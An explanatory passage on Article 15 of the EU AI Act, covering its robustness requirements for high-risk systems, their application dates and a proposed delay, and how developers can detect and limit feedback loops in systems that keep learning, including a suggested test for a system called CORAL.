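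Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise in the system or in its surroundings. It suggests measures such as backup and fail-safe plans. Under the Act's original timetable, the article would apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026 and to those in certain regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so a company would need to check which date now applies to its product.

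The article also requires developers of systems that continue to learn in use to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to deal with any such feedback loops. One practitioner whom Shome and colleagues interviewed deals with them by marking internet traffic that no model has influenced and retraining only on that traffic. A tester could look for a feedback loop in CORAL by running the same disruption stream twice, once with the classifier learning from its own guesses and once with it learning only from the person's labels, and comparing its accuracy after each run on a reserved set of ordinary pictures.
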